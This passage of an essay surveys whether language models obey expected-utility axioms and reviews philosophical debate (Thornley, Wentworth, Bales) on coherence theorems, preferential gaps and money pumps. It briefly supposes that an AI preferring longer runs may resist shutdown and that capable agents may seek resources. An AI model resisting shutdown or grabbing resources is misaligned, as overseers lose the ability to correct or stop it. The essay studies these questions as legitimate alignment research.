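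The result may not hold for other tasks. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players bet points on their guesses. It estimated that all five models tested distorted probabilities more than people do.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). Models that reason before answering complied more than models that answer at once. For independence, they checked whether a model's preference between two lotteries stayed the same when both were mixed with a third. But they told the models to maximize their monetary gain, and their sample question offers a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better regardless of one's attitude to risk, so an agent with Allais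 preferences would pass this test. A model that fails it has made a mistake.

The same researchers also offered choices between gambles and sure amounts without telling the models what to aim for. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as the gamble's expected value rose above the sure amount. The weight it gave each probability was close to the probability itself, which makes Allais preferences unlikely. When a prompt told the model to act afraid, it gave even high probabilities a low weight, so a final increase to certainty counted for much more than an equal increase lower down. Such weights can produce Allais's original pair of choices.

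*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models uniformly respected stochastic dominance. They did worst on "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which concerns whether adding another option changes how someone chooses among the existing ones. Despite its name, this condition is different from the independence axiom.

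Memorization makes all such results harder to interpret, since Allais's gambles and the usual human answers appear in many textbooks. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models of the GPT-4 generation on standard psychology questions. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, and so departed further from expected utility. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that models may absorb human patterns of choice from their training text. GPT-4o was clearly not repeating the human answers when it priced the 1992 gambles, but it may have recognized the gambles as exercises in calculating expected value.

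A convincing test would therefore use unfamiliar amounts and settings, with no instruction to maximize money. It would also have to allow for randomness, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that random choice can make even an expected-utility maximizer appear to have Allais preferences. Dividing both chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four. The same amount of noise then has a larger effect, so an agent that usually took the safer option will take the riskier one more often. Disappointment is easy to rule out when the subjects are models, because nobody needs to tell them how a gamble turned out.

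Even if a model passed, that would not show that it has goals. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning that Qwen3-8B produced when they asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The reasoning repeatedly returns to the option of answering "Indifferent", on the grounds that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money, and includes speculation about which answer the user expects. The model then chose the $30, as an expected-utility maximizer that wanted money would, but the reasoning contains little evidence that the model wanted money.

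## Thornley's objection: no theorem shows that other agents are exploitable

Shah accepts the coherence argument's conclusion but denies that it tells us much. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the argument's first premise, that there are theorems which state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley examines the theorems that writers on AI have cited for this claim and finds that none states or implies it.

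Thornley accepts that the theorems are true, but he thinks they don't prove that agents who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. He also thinks this claim is false, because some of these agents can avoid dominated strategies in every situation.

### What the cited theorems prove

| Theorem | What it proves | About dominated strategies? | What it assumes |
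|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximizes expected utility exactly when it satisfies the four axioms | No | Known probabilities, and the axioms, including completeness |
| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No | A different list of axioms, including completeness |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another route from axioms about preferences to expected utility | No | Its own list of axioms, including completeness |
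| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the laws of probability or it updates them in a nonstandard way | Yes, but they constrain only beliefs | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | No | Those conditions |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule out none of the possible circumstances | Yes | Complete and transitive preferences |

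The complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. But it assumes completeness, so it cannot show that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

Thornley also examines a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities, and finds that it overlooks the completeness and continuity axioms. For choices under risk, where independence matters, Omohundro offered a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence and still described his result as "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

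Thornley does not count the remaining arguments, money pumps, as theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose. One could turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by listing its assumptions as premises, much as Hammond did for independence. The theorem would then apply to advanced AI only if advanced AI satisfied those premises, and Thornley thinks there is good reason to doubt that it will satisfy the premises of the argument for completeness.

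### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. If you can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, you are indifferent, and one extra bill in either pot would make you prefer that pot. You can also lack a preference without being indifferent. If you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, you may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give you one.

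The second case is a preferential gap, which violates completeness. You have a preferential gap between two options if you prefer neither, and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. If you were indifferent between the egg and the album, you would have to prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, because you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. You can still pick one of two options when you have a preferential gap between them, perhaps by tossing a coin, so picking the album doesn't show that you were indifferent.

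The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. You own the egg. You know in advance that a dealer will offer to swap it for the album, and will then offer to swap the album back for the egg if you pay a one-dollar fee. You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you might accept the first offer. You also have no preference between the album and the egg at a cost of a dollar, so you might accept the second. You would then own the egg and be a dollar poorer than if you had refused the first offer.

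Your preferences allow you to make these trades but don't require you to make either one. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. You turned down the egg when you took the album, so you refuse to pay a dollar to swap the album for the egg. Keeping the album doesn't go against any of your preferences, since you did not prefer the egg at that price.

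Thornley argues that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A. That would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would be worse than A too, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A.

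Gustafsson has a stronger version of the pump, in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. He argues that taking the egg at a cost of a dollar cannot be irrational in itself, because separability requires the agent to compare it only with the album at that point. Since the two trades together are irrational, he concludes that the first must be the mistake. He derives from this a rule against entering such situations, and he uses the rule to build this pump. Thornley answers that an AI following his policy would not satisfy separability, so the stronger pump does not work on it. A commenter added that the rule is odd, since an agent can safely enter the situation and then decline the bad trade.

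Thornley corrected the policy after a commenter raised this kind of case. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 or nothing, and it loses. If someone then offers it $49, the original policy would make it refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. The agent can now take the $49, and it ends up with less than $50 because of bad luck rather than flawed preferences.

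### What this means for Allais preferences

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can violate independence without being vulnerable to the pump. For example, an agent might prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but have a gap between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. This violates independence, which requires it to prefer the 34% chance. But in the game where the switch starts on risky and someone sells a lock, none of its preferences require it to buy the lock, so it can keep its cent.

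This does not help an agent whose Allais preferences are complete, because such an agent prefers the riskier of the scaled-down gambles and will pay to get it. Lacking preferences between other options would not help either, because Gustafsson's coin case requires only the strict preferences for A over B and for D over C. Thornley's corrected policy does not stop the player in Yudkowsky's original game from paying twice, because the die roll resolves some uncertainty between the two payments.

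Such an agent can still avoid exploitation by being resolute. Resolute choice and Thornley's policy both give up separability. Under Thornley's policy, you refuse the dealer's second offer because of an option that is no longer open, and the resolute player leaves the switch on risky because of a plan made before the roll. But Thornley's policy never requires you to take something you like less than the alternative. The resolute player seems to do that when the die shows 12 and they pass up the certain $24,000, though defenders of resolute choice dispute this.

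This explains how Thornley can reject the money-pump argument for completeness and still defend independence. An agent with gaps in its preferences can give up separability without acting against any strict preference, but an agent with Allais preferences apparently can't. The difference also matters for predicting what agents will do, because an AI that reconsiders its choice after the roll has a reason to abandon a resolute plan, while you have no comparable reason to accept the dealer's second offer.

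An agent might rather act against its preferences than change them. One commenter observed that an agent can escape any money pump, even one that exploits circular preferences, by refusing whatever option would complete it. The agent may sometimes have to act against a preference, but changing its preferences would mean giving up something it cares about, which could be worse.

### Who made the strong claim?

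Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the title of Thornley's post plainly wrong because the cited results are real theorems and are relevant to coherence. He compared the title to saying that there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley replied that people can use "coherence theorem" for whatever they like, but that the premise of the coherence argument would still be false.

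Habryka also doubted that anyone believed the claim Thornley attacks, since it is easy to imagine a very powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one trivial case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was arguing against the weaker claim that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. An agent with gaps in its preferences that follows his policy is a counterexample to this claim even if it faces every possible situation.

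People did make claims of this kind. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes a possible theorem under which an agent without a consistent preference ordering must be pursuing dominated strategies, and adds that "broadly speaking, this is the sort of thing that coherence theorems say". Habryka has a point about Thornley's title, which could make readers think that Thornley denies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the error Thornley describes was real.

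More substantially, Habryka asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One commenter suggested an AI for which comparing everything would take too many resources, one that copies incomplete human values, and one that developers have trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Thornley has since proposed giving AIs incomplete preferences on purpose. An AI that prefers a longer run to a shorter one may resist shutdown, and one that prefers the shorter run may seek shutdown. Indifference would avoid both problems, but any small change to either option would end it, whereas a preferential gap would survive such changes.

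Yudkowsky objected that a trader could swap two goods in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, since an agent with no preference between them shouldn't object. That is true of an indifferent agent, but an agent with a gap can object, and under Thornley's policy it refuses the trade that would complete the pump. Yudkowsky also complained that even a rock escapes domination by having no preferences, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that does so. Thornley noted that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Another commenter described an agent that prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only when it has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. If this agent also follows Thornley's policy, it is hard to see how a trader could exploit it.

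Thornley conceded more on transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A. An agent that knew about these offers in advance would take A at the start. But Thornley said he had become less convinced that we can reasonably assume advanced AIs will have this knowledge, so there may be some reason to expect them to have transitive preferences. His argument that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences relies on the same assumption.

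### Agents that come to look complete

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, distinguished how an agent represents its preferences from how it looks from outside. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has incomplete preferences and a memory. As it makes more choices, the memory restricts what it will do later, so the agent will eventually look to an observer as if its preferences were complete.

Thornley called these great points and said he was still working out his view. The discussion that followed suggests that an agent may be slow to start acting as if its preferences were complete. If it has chosen A over B, it must from then on act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B. It can still lack a preference between A and B, and between A and a slightly better version of B. After a wide enough variety of choices, it would act as if its preferences were complete, but it might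 never face those choices.

Another commenter argued that decision theory deals only with behavior, so an agent that acts as if it has complete preferences has them. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavors, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about sequences of trades, as in Shah's construction, it is making no mistake. To predict what the agent will do, we have to specify what its preferences are about, and once we have done that, we can also see preference gaps in its behavior.

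A weaker theorem may be true. A commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random at the start of each game and then maximized it. The agent prefers one option to another when every function it might pick ranks that option higher, and it has a gap when the functions disagree. Thornley thought the conjecture sounded good and pointed to a published theorem that roughly matches it. Such an agent could still be dangerous. For example, if all the functions favor acquiring resources, the agent will prefer to acquire them despite its gaps.

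### Wentworth's subagents and toy theorem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, defended incomplete preferences before Thornley did. His *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers anchovy pizza when they have anchovy and mushroom when they have mushroom, so they never trade. No utility function over toppings can represent these preferences, but they don't necessarily make the person exploitable. One can model such a person as a committee whose members have different utility functions and trade only when they all agree.

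Thornley found a weakness in the rule of trading only for something strictly better. Suppose the agent has A, can trade it for B, and can then trade B for A plus a dollar. It has a preferential gap between A and B, so it refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

John Wentworth reversed his position in *Why Not Subagents?*, four years after his original essay. He argued that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the system can do better by its original preferences if it makes a contract, commits itself in advance or modifies itself so that its preferences become more complete. In the case just described, it would gain a dollar by committing to both trades.

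But the agent could also get the dollar, and keep its gap between A and B, by comparing whole plans at the start and ruling out any that leads to something worse than another plan would. Contracts between subagents may also be hard to make, and bargainers with private information sometimes fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. Wentworth's argument shows that agents have a reason to coordinate their choices over time, but not that they must end up with complete preferences.

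*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers a world in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and the agent's values concern only the final state. It proves that some policies are optimal only if the agent values every final state equally. Its example is an agent that can move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, state S must be at least as good as state T, because the agent stays in S when it could move to T. It also stays in T when it could move to S, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states.

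This is much like the pizza eater who never trades. Thornley could accept the theorem's conclusion that such behavior does not maximize anything interesting about the final state. The theorem does not show that the agent ends up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

The theorem is a better answer to Shah. If an agent's values concern only a distant outcome, some behaviors do not maximize any such values in a nontrivial way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this depends on giving no rewards along the way, because every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards at each step.

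Readers commenting on *a simple toy coherence theorem* pointed out that the result also depends on whether the final state includes a record of the route taken. Suppose an agent goes to prize room A when it enters by the front door and to prize room B when it enters by the side door, though it could reach either room both times. If only the room matters, the two rooms must be equally good. But if the final state records the route, the agent may prefer reaching A by the front door and B by the side door. Steven Byrnes considered this mostly a technicality, since in the real world there are different ways to reach the same outcome, as far as anyone can measure.

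None of this bears directly on Allais preferences, because the theorem involves no uncertainty. The agent never faces a lottery, so independence never applies. The paper calls the lack of uncertainty the most important respect in which the theorem is a toy.

### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, also concludes that the argument fails, but for different reasons. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he divides the argument into three claims and rejects all of them: that agents who break any of the axioms are exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing that such an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility would help us predict what it does.

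Bales's objection to the claim about exploitability concerns continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. The person gets a real reduction in risk each time, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, even if it looks foolish. Bales accepts that exploitability arguments exist for the other three axioms, including independence. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. Thornley, however, wants to know whether the AI will decide by maximizing expected utility.

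Bales also doubts that AI will avoid every possible form of exploitation, even if developers work hard to make it capable. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. An exploitable agent is harmed only if someone knows about the weakness and can use it. Immunity to money pumps also gives limited protection, since an exploiter can use fraud, threats or better information instead.

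Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. An agent could put the effort of satisfying the axioms into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, though an AI could approximate it. And an AI that designs a successor may not want to correct its own preferences in the successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences might pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse.

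His third objection is essentially Shah's, that any behavior maximizes expected utility if there are no limits on the utility function. Bales thinks researchers could supply such limits by studying current AI systems or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. They would then rely on knowledge about AI that the axioms do not provide.

Bales still thinks that efforts to make AI capable will probably push it closer to being an agent that nobody can exploit, most strongly in situations it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. He suggests using expected utility theory as one model among several, alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goals. In some cases, he thinks, identifying an AI's likely goals may matter more than finding the right formal model of how it decides.
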